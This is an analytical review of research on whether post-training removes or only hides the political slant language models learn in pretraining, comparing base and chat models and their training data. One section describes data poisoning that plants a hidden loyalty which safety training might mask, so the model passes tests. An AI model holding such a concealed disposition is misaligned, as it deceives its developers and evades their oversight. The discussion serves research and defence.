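# Whether post-training removes or only hides the political slant a language model learns in pretraining

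## What has to be judged, and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. When people ask such a model many political questions, its answers can lean to one side, a pattern researchers call a political slant. A slant consists of stances, which are consistent tendencies to support or oppose a given policy or political actor. Developers build these models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and absorbs the political content in it. During post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. Researchers disagree about whether post-training removes the leanings a model acquired in pretraining or only keeps them out of its ordinary answers. Someone who reads only those answers cannot tell which has happened.

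### How a model is made

A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given the first part of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and pretraining nudges the weights so as to lower the average, over the whole corpus, of

−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

This quantity, the cross-entropy, is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. It does not reward statements for being fair or true. A model does well by continuing each text in that text's own manner, whether it is a union newsletter or a libertarian blog.

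Pretraining produces the base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens it to an author who can write many characters, or personas. A base model can already serve as a rough assistant if a developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and has the model continue it. But the model is only continuing a document, and a different opening would produce a different speaker.

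Post-training makes the assistant the default speaker, and the result is the chat model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer collects example prompts with the answers it wants and trains the model to predict those answers, by the same next-token method as before. Preference optimization follows, using pairs of answers to one prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns from such comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to maximize

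E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model π has drifted from π_ref, the model at the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without the scoring model or the reinforcement learning loop.

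Preference training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. This discourages changes to habits that no preference pair addresses, so one would expect much of the earlier model to survive this step. But the reference is normally the model after SFT, so the penalty protects only what remained after SFT.

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. These three stages produce the base model. The chat version then goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in which the reward depends largely on checkable results,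 such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The post-training data are much smaller. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists about 3 gigabytes for SFT against roughly 4 terabytes for the main pretraining set.

Other developers use different post-training methods, so a finding about one model may not apply to another. Meta's Llama 3.1, the model that Tam examines, went through several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Pretraining and post-training can also overlap. The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data into the later part of pretraining, so its base model had already been trained on some assistant-style text.

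### How researchers measure slant

The most familiar instrument is the Political Compass Test, a public web quiz. As Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, it has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model picks a side only when forced, its choice is poor evidence about the model. Tam similarly objects that a forced choice leaves no room for balance, so the test cannot distinguish a model that favours liberal policies from one whose forced answers happen to match liberal ones on those questions.

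Ceron and colleagues use a more careful questionnaire, with 239 statements from voting advice applications, the websites that match European voters to parties. One statement is "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week", and agreement counts as support for an expanded welfare state. The model gets the statement in six versions (the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an inversion of the meaning), each with 12 different instructions, and answers each of the 72 resulting prompts 30 times, giving 2,160 answers. An answer in favour of free childcare moves the score towards 1 and an answer against it moves the score towards −1, so a model that favoured it in 85% of answers and opposed it in the other 15% would score 0.7. The model's stance on welfare policy is its average score across all the statements on that policy.

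A score near 1 or −1 means the model is consistent. A score near 0 can come from a model with no lean, one whose answers alternate between the two camps, or one that has not understood the task.

Other researchers score models against real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They read off the probability that a model gives to each answer letter, which yields a distribution over the options, and compare it with the distribution among respondents. Their yardstick is the Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that one would have to move the answers to turn one distribution into the other. With N options in order, the similarity on one question is

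1 − WD / (N − 1)

and the overall score averages this over the questions. Suppose that every respondent chose "A great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "Not at all". A model certain of the neighbouring option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model certain of "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

Running the comparison separately for each party's supporters measures slant. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts the share of questions on which a model's answers are closer to those of Democratic-leaning respondents than to those of Republican-leaning ones. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tests decisions rather than opinions by having models vote on 48 real Swiss federal referenda and comparing their votes with the outcomes and the parties' recommendations.

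Open-ended tests have no answer options. Tam gives models unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and examines how they continue them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios, on topics such as unionizing at work, in which the pressure to take a side grows over four stages. Judge models then score the replies for political values and degree of commitment. Free writing is closer to how people use assistants, and it lets a model hedge, but the scorer may have its own leanings.

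Comparing a base model with its chat version requires a test that works on both, and such a test is hard to design. A base model has little or no training in answering questions. Santurkar and colleagues get round this by using the probabilities the model assigns to each answer letter. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) write the opening of an interview and let the base model continue as the participant. Chat models present a different problem, because post-training tends to reward answers that please the user. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a political quiz contains hints about who is asking, and that part of a model's score may come from adapting its answers to that imagined person.

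### Four accounts of what post-training does

Post-training may override a pretrained slant, meaning that it replaces the old stance and no ordinary change of conditions brings that stance back. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lends this some support by arguing that SFT and RLHF alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so a chat model is not a neutral core with a removable filter. This is a good reason to reject the filter picture, but it does not show that the old stance is gone, because the same weights can encode both a stance and the conditions under which the model does not express it.

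Tam defends the view that post-training masks the slant. On her account, post-training leaves the model's representation of partisanship in place and cuts its connection to the text the model writes, so the old stance no longer shows but could return. The word "mask" can also suggest that the model has hidden purposes. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of an AI assistant. In the "masked shoggoth" picture, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the underlying model has purposes of its own and plays the assistant to serve them. In the other, the model is like an operating system that merely runs the assistant as a character. A slant could survive behind neutral answers in either case, so evidence of masking is not evidence that the model has purposes of its own.

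If both stages lean the same way, one would expect post-training to amplify the slant. Ceron and colleagues assume that pretraining does the most to shape a model's views and that post-training mainly refines them, unless a developer sets out to change them. A mild lean in the base model would then become a firm lean to the same side in the chat model.

Finally, post-training may add a slant that the base model did not have. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical preferences, such as favouring one country over another, chiefly to post-training, though it allows that post-training may strengthen a preference already present. A slant that is absent from the base model's score could still come from the pretraining corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers in the corpus,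 along with those speakers' values. If so, a developer who rewards only politeness and care might select a type of speaker who, in the corpus, also tends to hold certain political views.

All four accounts can be true of the same model on different issues. Post-training might override its stance on same-sex marriage, mask its stance on abortion, amplify its stance on climate policy and add a stance on Taiwan. A single left-right score would average these effects together, so each issue has to be judged separately.

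Five tests are relevant to whether post-training removes the slant or only hides it. Some use activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Others use role prompts, which tell the model to answer as somebody else, or train the finished chat model further.

| Test | Override | Mask | Amplify | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base against chat scores | Base model leans; chat model has lost the lean or leans the other way | Base model leans; chat model looks neutral in ordinary answers | Both lean the same way, the chat model further | Base model has no lean; chat model has one |
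| Match with the training data | Chat model follows the post-training data where they contradict the pretraining data | Base model follows the pretraining data; post-training data mostly teach balance or refusal | Both sets of data lean the same way | Only the post-training data, or the preferences behind them, lean |
| Internal activations | Strengthening the traces of the old stance does not bring it back into answers | Old stance remains readable, and strengthening it brings it back | The same internal pattern drives answers in both models, more strongly in the chat model | A pattern that drives answers appears only after post-training |
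| Other languages and role prompts | New stance holds, except as far as the role itself demands | Old stance returns, most of all where post-training reached least | Lean stays on the same side, weaker where post-training reached least | Lean fades towards neutral where post-training reached least |
| Further training | New stance survives unrelated training; the old one is as slow to teach as any other | Quick rebound to the old stance | Drop to a weaker lean on the same side | Drop to no lean |

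When the chat model comes out neutral, scores alone cannot distinguish override from masking, because both predict the same base and chat scores. Scores are also poor at distinguishing amplification from addition. If a base model has a real lean but answers too erratically for the test to detect it, an amplified slant will look like an added one. If the old stance returns even once in a well-controlled test, that is strong evidence against override on that issue. Support for override builds only slowly, through repeated failures to bring the stance back.

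### Knowing what partisans say and being disposed to say it

A model trained on millions of political documents can report what partisans say, and it would be of little use for studying politics if it couldn't. That ability is different from being disposed to say the same things. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish estimation, in which a model states how a group's answers divide (for instance, what share of Republicans favour a higher minimum wage), from emulation, in which it answers as one member of the group would. Estimation doesn't require the model to have a political lean of its own. Neither does emulation when the prompt names the group, since a capable model can imitate either party. Disposition shows in what the model says when nothing in the prompt calls for a side, and in whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

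Each of the five tests can detect one property when it is meant to detect the other. A base model's continuation may show only which speaker the opening words made likely. A correlation between the model's answers and its training data may likewise show only that the model reports the views most common in that data. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, may separate Democratic from Republican text because the model represents the difference, regardless of which side its own answers would favour. A role prompt tells the model to play a part, and the model usually does. Further training on partisan text may take effect quickly because the model has already learned the material.

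This matters most for the choice between override and mask. Post-training that had thoroughly overridden a stance would still leave the model knowing what each party believes, so the survival of that knowledge fits both accounts. Masking needs evidence that the old stance has a pull of its own. One control is to try for the opposite stance with equal effort. If a model slides back to its pretrained position much more readily than it moves to the contrary one, knowledge alone is a poor explanation, because the model knows both. (It may know one side better, if the corpus was lopsided, so the control is not perfect.)

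### Why the answer matters for a planted loyalty

Suppose somebody slips text into a pretraining corpus to give the model a hidden loyalty, a disposition to secretly favour a particular person, group or state (the "principal"). The developer doesn't know about it and applies the usual safety training, the part of post-training meant to stop harmful or disloyal behaviour. If post-training generally overrides what the model learned in pretraining, safety training gives some protection even against a loyalty that nobody has found. If post-training generally masks it, the model may pass the developer's tests with the loyalty intact, and the developer is worse off than before because the warning signs are gone. If post-training amplifies existing dispositions, a loyalty that happens to agree with the post-training data could come out stronger. If post-training can add new dispositions, its data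 need guarding too. Political slant is the best-studied disposition that can be followed through both stages, but it is an imperfect stand-in for a hidden loyalty, which may show only under a rare activation condition that safety training never touches.

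## Comparing a base model with its chat version

The most direct test is to ask a model the same political questions before and after post-training and compare the answers. Most researchers who have tried this found the base model near the political centre and the chat version to its left. Several groups got the chat result with different questions, so it is fairly secure. The base result is harder to interpret, because a model can score near the centre for reasons unrelated to moderate politics.

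### The procedure

Both versions should get the same questions, in a form that both can handle. A chat model asked whether it supports a policy will usually answer or decline, but a base model may continue with another question, as if writing out the survey form. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) therefore ended his prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:", which make the model more likely to continue with one of the allowed answers.

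Each question needs several runs because a language model normally draws its next token at random from the likely ones, and a single answer may be untypical. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as always choosing whichever option comes first, so half the runs should list "Support" first and the other half "Oppose".

Researchers also need to count the invalid answers and sort them by type, because post-training may have taught a model to refuse on purpose, while a rambling answer mostly means that the test has failed. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 gave an invalid answer 33% of the time, mostly because it claimed to have no political preferences. The base models averaged 42%, usually because their text contained none of the allowed answers or made no sense.

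Finally, the scores need a human benchmark, because the zero point of a web quiz is set by its makers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took questions on matters such as abortion, gun control and healthcare from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study (CES), which surveys 60,000 American voters at a time. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of answers on which voters differ most. For 2022, this sum accounts for 32% of the variation across 46 questions and separates the parties well, with strong Democrats averaging about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Applying the same weights to a model's answers scores the model on the same scale as the voters.

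A model that answers at random will also get a position on such a scale, and that position may not look odd, so the comparison should include a random answerer.

### Early results and their weak point

Rozado ran his tests in December 2023 and January 2024. He gave 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass, to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of the tests. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, where they scored in the middle. He then gave the same tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families and compared their results with randomly chosen answers. The base models scored very close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from the random ones.

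Rozado called the base result suggestive but inconclusive, and his own checks support that caution. He had GPT-3.5 match each reply to one of the allowed answers, then compared a sample of these labels with his own reading. The two agreed on 93% of the sampled replies from chat models but only 56% of those from base models. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for chat models and 0.41 for base models. So a large share of the base replies had no clear stance, or possibly none at all. When he dropped the closing phrase, allowed longer replies and made the models' choices less random, the base models' invalid answers rose to 60%.

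Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built a more careful test. They took 89 political statements, partly from the Political Compass and partly from the World Values Survey, an established academic questionnaire. Every statement came in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a reversal that expresses the other side's view. They combined these with ten lead-ins and ran each combination three times on 11 models, which gave 88,110 replies. For left-wing statements they subtracted the share of replies that disagreed from the share that agreed, did the same for right-wing statements, and computed

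(score on right-wing statements − score on left-wing statements) / 2

The result ranges from −1, if a model's answers always favor the left, to 1, if they always favor the right. The reversed statements keep a model that agrees with everything from appearing slanted, because agreeing with both a statement and its opposite cancels out.

No model scored clearly on the right. In all three families that the researchers could compare (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the base models scored around zero and the chat versions scored further left. But the confidence intervals for the base models were much wider. The researchers discarded every reply that their classifier could not label with at least 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. A large portion of the base models' replies were either too unclear to label or unrelated to the statement.

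A base model's measured slant can depend heavily on the lead-in. After "Give your opinion on the provided statement", the base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing. After "Please respond to the provided statement", it looked strongly right-wing, while the chat version still leaned left. Chat models also varied with the lead-in, but Faulborn and colleagues could not get them to switch sides. The reason may be that the opening words determine which kind of writer a base model imitates. If so, an average over ten lead-ins could be near zero even if none of those writers is near the political centre.

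### How a false centre arises

Suppose that only 30% of a base model's answers depend on what the question is about, and that the rest fall evenly on both sides by chance. Among the answers that do follow content, 80% are left-wing and 20% right-wing. Counting a left-wing answer as +1 and a right-wing one as −1, the net score is

0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.18

The score of 0.18 makes the model look close to neutral, although its meaningful answers lean left by 0.60. If post-training taught the model to answer the question 95% of the time and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The slant would appear to roughly triple, even though the model would still take the same side in the same proportion when it answers.

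A model that always picks the first option scores exactly zero, the political centre, when its answers are averaged over both option orders. On a liberal proposal, it gives the liberal answer (+1) when "Support" comes first and the conservative answer (−1) when "Oppose" comes first. The two scores cancel in the same way on every other question. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Nemo chose the first option on every question, in both orders, and they left it out of their analysis. If they had included it and averaged over the two orders, it would have looked perfectly centrist.

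Balancing the order of the answer options prevents a false slant, but it can also make a model look centrist when it isn't. Besides the average, a study must report how often the model gave the same answer in both orders.

Chat models can also look centrist when a question's political direction is unclear. Aldahoul and colleagues also had chat models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases. On the court cases, the typical model sided with the usual Democratic and Republican votes about equally often. The researchers attribute this to the text of bills and cases, which rarely makes the partisan direction obvious, so the votes scatter. GLM 5 Turbo, a chat model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the most liberal models on the voter survey but among the nearest to the centre on the court cases, so its court results are weak evidence that it has moderate views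 on law.

### Three model families on American survey questions

Aldahoul and colleagues made the most informative of these comparisons, because they accounted for answer order and measured the models against real voters. They compared the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all released in 2024. Each version answered the CES questions five times in each of the two answer orders. The researchers kept the most common answer to each question and placed these answers together on the voters' scale.

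The base models mostly landed within about one point of the voters who identify with neither party. Llama was the exception. On the 2022 questions its base version scored −1.73, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong Democrat. All the chat versions ended up near the strong Democrats. In 2022 they clustered around −2.75, where strong Democrats average −3.06, and in 2024 they fell between −1.84 and −2.66, where strong Democrats average −2.53. The distance each family moved to the left was:

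| Model family | Points moved, 2022 questions | Points moved, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In the title of their chart, they attribute the slant to instruction tuning and not to pretraining, but in the text they write more carefully that post-training "introduced or substantially amplified" it. The Llama result supports the more careful wording, at least for the 2022 questions, where well over half of the chat model's distance from zero was already present in the base model. The three families also started in different places and finished close together, as one would expect if developers' post-training data and preferences resemble one another. But their pretraining corpora probably overlap a good deal too, so the convergence doesn't show which stage is responsible.

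Post-training also changed how the answers hang together. The researchers coded each answer as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal and took the variance of a model's answers. If a share p of them is conservative, the variance is

4p(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer falls on one side. The median voter scores about 0.79, which corresponds to a split of roughly 73 to 27, and strong partisans average 0.61, or about 81 to 19. The three base models were at least as mixed as the median voter, with a nearly even division between conservative and liberal answers. Their chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. So the base models' place in the centre came from answers on both sides that offset one another.

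An even division is also what a coin would give, and here the check on answer order becomes important. If a model tossed a coin for each question, its most common answers in the two orders would match about half the time. If it always took the first option, they would never match. In the three base models that the researchers kept, more than 85% of the answers matched. Suppose a share f of the questions gets a stable answer and chance decides the others. Then

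f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.85

which gives f = 0.70. On this reckoning at least 70% of the answers were stable. Random answers could then have shrunk a lean by three tenths at most, so that a measured 0.18 would stand for a true lean of no more than 0.26. That is far from the 0.60 in the example above. Noise of this kind can't plausibly turn a strong Democrat into a centrist, and for Falcon and Qwen the move to the left looks real.

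A model that says "Support" to everything, wherever the word appears, would still pass this check because it gives the same answers in both orders. It would also score somewhere in the middle on a questionnaire that mixes liberal and conservative proposals. Researchers need reversed statements, like those of Faulborn and colleagues, to detect this habit. Even then, the two answers cancel to a score of zero, so the researcher has to check how often the model agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

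Another difficulty is that Aldahoul and colleagues' standard prompt asks the model to pretend to be an American voter. A base model that takes this as a cue to predict an ordinary voter's answers should correctly give answers near the middle of the electorate. When the researchers removed this instruction for chat models, the answers stayed largely the same (a kappa of about 0.7). They report no such test for the base models, which the instruction is more likely to influence.

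### Base models that already leaned

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found a lean in base models with a different kind of question. They asked each of 18 chat models 100 times to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected 2024 presidential candidates, alternating the order of the names. Sixteen of the models chose Biden every time. Of three base models given the same test, Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden 100 times, Llama-3-70B 85 times and Mixtral-8×7B 47 times. The chat versions of all three chose him 100 times.

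Recording the order of the names makes it possible to separate Llama's preference for Biden from its tendency to choose the first name. All 15 of its votes for Trump came when his name was first. If half the trials put Trump first, the model chose Biden in all 50 trials with Biden's name first and in 35 of the 50 with Trump's name first. The order clearly affected its choices, but it still preferred Biden when Trump's name came first. Mixtral's 47 votes are consistent with chance. The test can't establish whether post-training strengthened Qwen's preference, because the base model's score was already at the maximum.

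The researchers also asked open questions about the two men's policies on 45 topics, where there are no options whose order could matter. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated each reply. Base models wrote more favourably about Biden's policies than about Trump's, and their chat versions more so:

| Question asked for | Biden's advantage in tone, base models | Biden's advantage in tone, chat versions |
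|---|---|---|
| A neutral description | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already had about two thirds of the chat versions' gap on neutral descriptions, but almost none of it on negative effects. Potter and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified an existing lean.

These results conflict less directly with the near-centre CES scores than they may seem to. The two sets of results come from different versions of Llama and Qwen, and the Qwen base model that chose Biden every time is about ten times the size of the one that scored near the centre. The questions also differ. When a model chooses between named candidates, it can draw on a great deal of text about them, and a base model might pick Biden partly because its training data includes reports that he beat Trump in 2020. The tone of a passage on Trump's policies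 may likewise follow the tone of the news reports the model was trained on. In either case, the model could be reproducing patterns in text about two politicians without having a general lean on policy.

### Giving the model a person's earlier answers

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, addressed the base models' incoherence. When asked a political question without any examples, the Llama and OLMo base models usually had neither "yes" nor "no" among their ten most likely next tokens. So the researchers showed the model 60 political questions with the answers one member of the Swiss parliament had given, then had it predict that member's answer to one more. They repeated this for up to 192 members and seven statements about values. The bias on a statement is the average probability the model gave to "yes" minus the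 share of members who said yes. A model that gave every member's actual answer a probability of 100% would have no bias on this measure, whichever way the parliament leans. But a model can predict every answer correctly and still show a bias if it gives higher probabilities to its correct "yes" answers than to its correct "no" answers.

They report that instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most statements, with a few reversals. They also report that no model except GPT-3.5 showed a systematic liberal or conservative tilt. For Llama 3.1 70B, also one of Aldahoul and colleagues' three models, the average size of the bias was 9.2 percentage points in the base version and 9.4 in the chat version. This looks like strong evidence that post-training changes little.

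The underlying probabilities are evidence against this reading. The base version of the 70B model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, and its answers seldom differed much from that. The chat version averaged 50%, but its probabilities were often close to 0% or 100%. On five of the seven statements the members were split fairly evenly, so a model that always gave "yes" about 55% would show little bias on those five and more on the two lopsided ones. The base model's results fit that pattern. About 30% of members agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time; the base model gave "yes" about 51% and the chat version about 3%. About 89% agreed that digitalization brings many more opportunities than risks; the base model gave "yes" about 65% and the chat version about 90%.

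The reversal the researchers list on stay-at-home parenting is therefore a move from near-indifference to an almost certain "no". The base model also predicted the members' answers correctly only 54.5% of the time, less often than if it had always given the majority's answer (61.6%). The chat version was correct 83.9% of the time. So the base model's small bias is partly another false centre. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias more than doubled with post-training, from 12.8 to 28.7 points.

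Some of the larger changes do have a political direction. Both Llama models moved about 47 points away from the statement on stay-at-home parenting. They also moved away from the statement that punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, the 8B model by 23 points and the 70B model by 16. Both changes are toward the liberal side, in line with the survey results. But the 8B model moved 19 points the other way on whether the innocent have anything to fear from state security measures.

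Another reason to expect small effects from this method is that sixty answers from a real politician give the model a lot of information about whom it is imitating, which leaves less room for any lean it would show on its own. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score could still show bias without the examples. They also found that the results were almost as stable when they replaced a real member's answers with random ones, which suggests that the examples mainly teach the model to reply "yes" or "no". This did not work for every model, as the base version of OLMo answered "no" every time.

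### Reading a centre score

A centre score is stronger evidence about a base model's politics when the model's answers have been checked for consistency. If the answers can't be distinguished from random ones, as in Rozado's study, the score is no evidence for or against a political lean. If the answers stay the same when the options are reordered and the questions are reworded, a centre score is evidence against a strong, uniform lean in what the model says when the prompt doesn't call for a side. Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 come closest to meeting that standard, though the published checks for them cover only the answer order. For these two, it is hard to argue that the base model already answered like a strong Democrat and that post-training only made it articulate.

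Even if a base model reliably scores at the political centre, its chat version's slant could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning. Rozado suggests that a lean could derive from the pretraining corpus and emerge only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. This would happen if conservative and liberal writers balanced out in the base model and post-training then made the model answer as a kind of speaker who tends to be liberal. Fine-tuning can also create a lean directly, as Rozado showed by slanting models on purpose. One way to tell these apart would be to prompt the base model with the opening of a conversation with a helpful assistant, since that is the role the chat model plays. If the base model leaned left in that role but scored at the centre elsewhere, that would point to the corpus.

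Another limitation is that Aldahoul and colleagues report only one overall score for each base model, so their scores can't show on which issues post-training moved the models. Most of their full set of chat models stood to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties' strong supporters on gun control, immigration and taxes.

Faulborn and colleagues, Aldahoul and colleagues, and Potter and colleagues all compared base models with their chat versions. The chat version leaned left or favoured Biden in every model family they compared, so their results mainly bear on whether post-training adds a slant or amplifies an existing one. Llama 3.1 70B and at least two of Potter and colleagues' three base models fit amplification. Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 fit addition, or amplification of a lean too slight for the survey to detect. The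 question of whether post-training overrides a slant or masks it arises when the base version leans and the chat version does not. GPT-4 would be an obvious candidate because it scored close to neutral in Faulborn and colleagues' test, but they had no base version to compare it with.

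## Tracing the slant to the data of each training stage

If a chat model leans left and its base version barely does, post-training either added the extra lean or brought out something learned in pretraining. When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can look for the source by sampling documents from each training stage and classifying them by political leaning and by stance on particular policies. They then measure the model's own stances after each stage and compare them with those in the documents.

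Ceron and colleagues did this for three models whose training data don't overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, an older research model. Only Olmo 3 came with open post-training data and intermediate versions, so all their comparisons between stages depend on that one family.

### Counting political documents

The researchers drew about 500,000 documents at random from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out code and mathematics and discarded non-English text, so the counts exclude, for example, Chinese state media in the original language. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. A document counted as political if at least one model labelled it left- or right-leaning. When the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used the more accurate model's label.

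| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
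| DPO data | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a side, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. Post-training therefore adds little political text, but that text is much more one-sided, and the model is trained on it last. The datasets for the previous generation, Olmo 2, differ even more, with about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining, 12 in SFT and six in DPO.

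The classifier makes mistakes, but they probably don't explain the imbalance. On 2,923 news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it mistook left-leaning articles for neutral ones. The true ratios may therefore be higher. Ceron and colleagues also matched web addresses to 94 large news outlets. In the three corpora that record addresses, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the imbalance but is weak evidence of its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning.

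It is less clear why the SFT data are so lopsided. Stereotypes, inclusion and harmful requests are among the most frequent topics of the political documents in these data. Some of the left-leaning examples may therefore have been written to teach the assistant to be respectful rather than to promote a policy, and a classifier would reasonably label them as progressive.

### From documents to stances

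A count of left and right documents doesn't show what a corpus favours on a given issue. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each political document supports or opposes eight policies. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

(S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents support stronger environmental protection and 217 oppose it, which gives a score of 0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. On law and order, 705 documents are in support and 919 are opposed, which gives −0.13. The models' answers to the voting-advice questionnaire are also scored from −1 to 1.

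The text in all six datasets leans towards social welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and a liberal society, and against free-market economics, budget cuts, limits on migration and tougher law and order. The SFT data have a significantly stronger stance than the pooled pretraining data on five of these eight policies, and the DPO data do on three. Olmo 3's answers also lean the same way at every stage of training, though the base model's stances are weak and, on two policies, don't differ significantly from zero.

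The researchers then computed the Pearson correlation between the eight stances in each dataset and the eight stances of the model trained on it. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation. For the Olmo 3 base model, the correlation was 0.92 with the main pretraining corpus and 0.91 with the later one. It was 0.96 between the model after SFT and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the model after DPO and the DPO data. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, it was 0.88.

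Pythia's correlation was only 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relation. Ceron and colleagues attribute this result to the large number of invalid answers. The other intervals are also wide, because each correlation uses only eight points. For the Olmo 3 base model and the later pretraining corpus, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.96 after SFT is not evidence of a closer match.

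### A weak lean can match the data closely

Correlations this high may seem hard to square with the survey results, in which most base models scored near the centre. But a correlation ignores the size of the stances. The following numbers are invented:

| Policy | Training data | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Social welfare | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
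| Limits on migration | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| Free markets | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.10 |

Each of the base model's stances is a fifth of the chat model's. If d stands for the stances in the data and m for those of the model, the correlation is

r = Σ(d − mean of d)(m − mean of m) / √[Σ(d − mean of d)² × Σ(m − mean of m)²]

For the chat model this comes to 1.08 / √(1.16 × 1.04), or 0.98. For the base model it is 0.216 / √(1.16 × 0.0416), which is also 0.98. The results match because dividing every stance by five divides both the numerator and the denominator by five.

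A left-right score, however, shrinks as the stances weaken. Supporting the first two policies and opposing the last two are left-wing positions, so the chat model leans left by an average of (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.50. The base model's average is 0.10, which most studies would report as close to the centre. A base model can therefore score near the centre and still reflect the pattern in its data.

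This means that studies that find base models near the centre and studies that find the chat model's stances already present in them can both be right about the same model. But the two kinds of study tested different models, so nobody has shown that Falcon 3 or Qwen 2.5, the clearest near-centre cases on the voter survey, have such a faint pattern. It is also unclear whether the base model's stances are small because its lean is mild or because few of its answers respond to the question.

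### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

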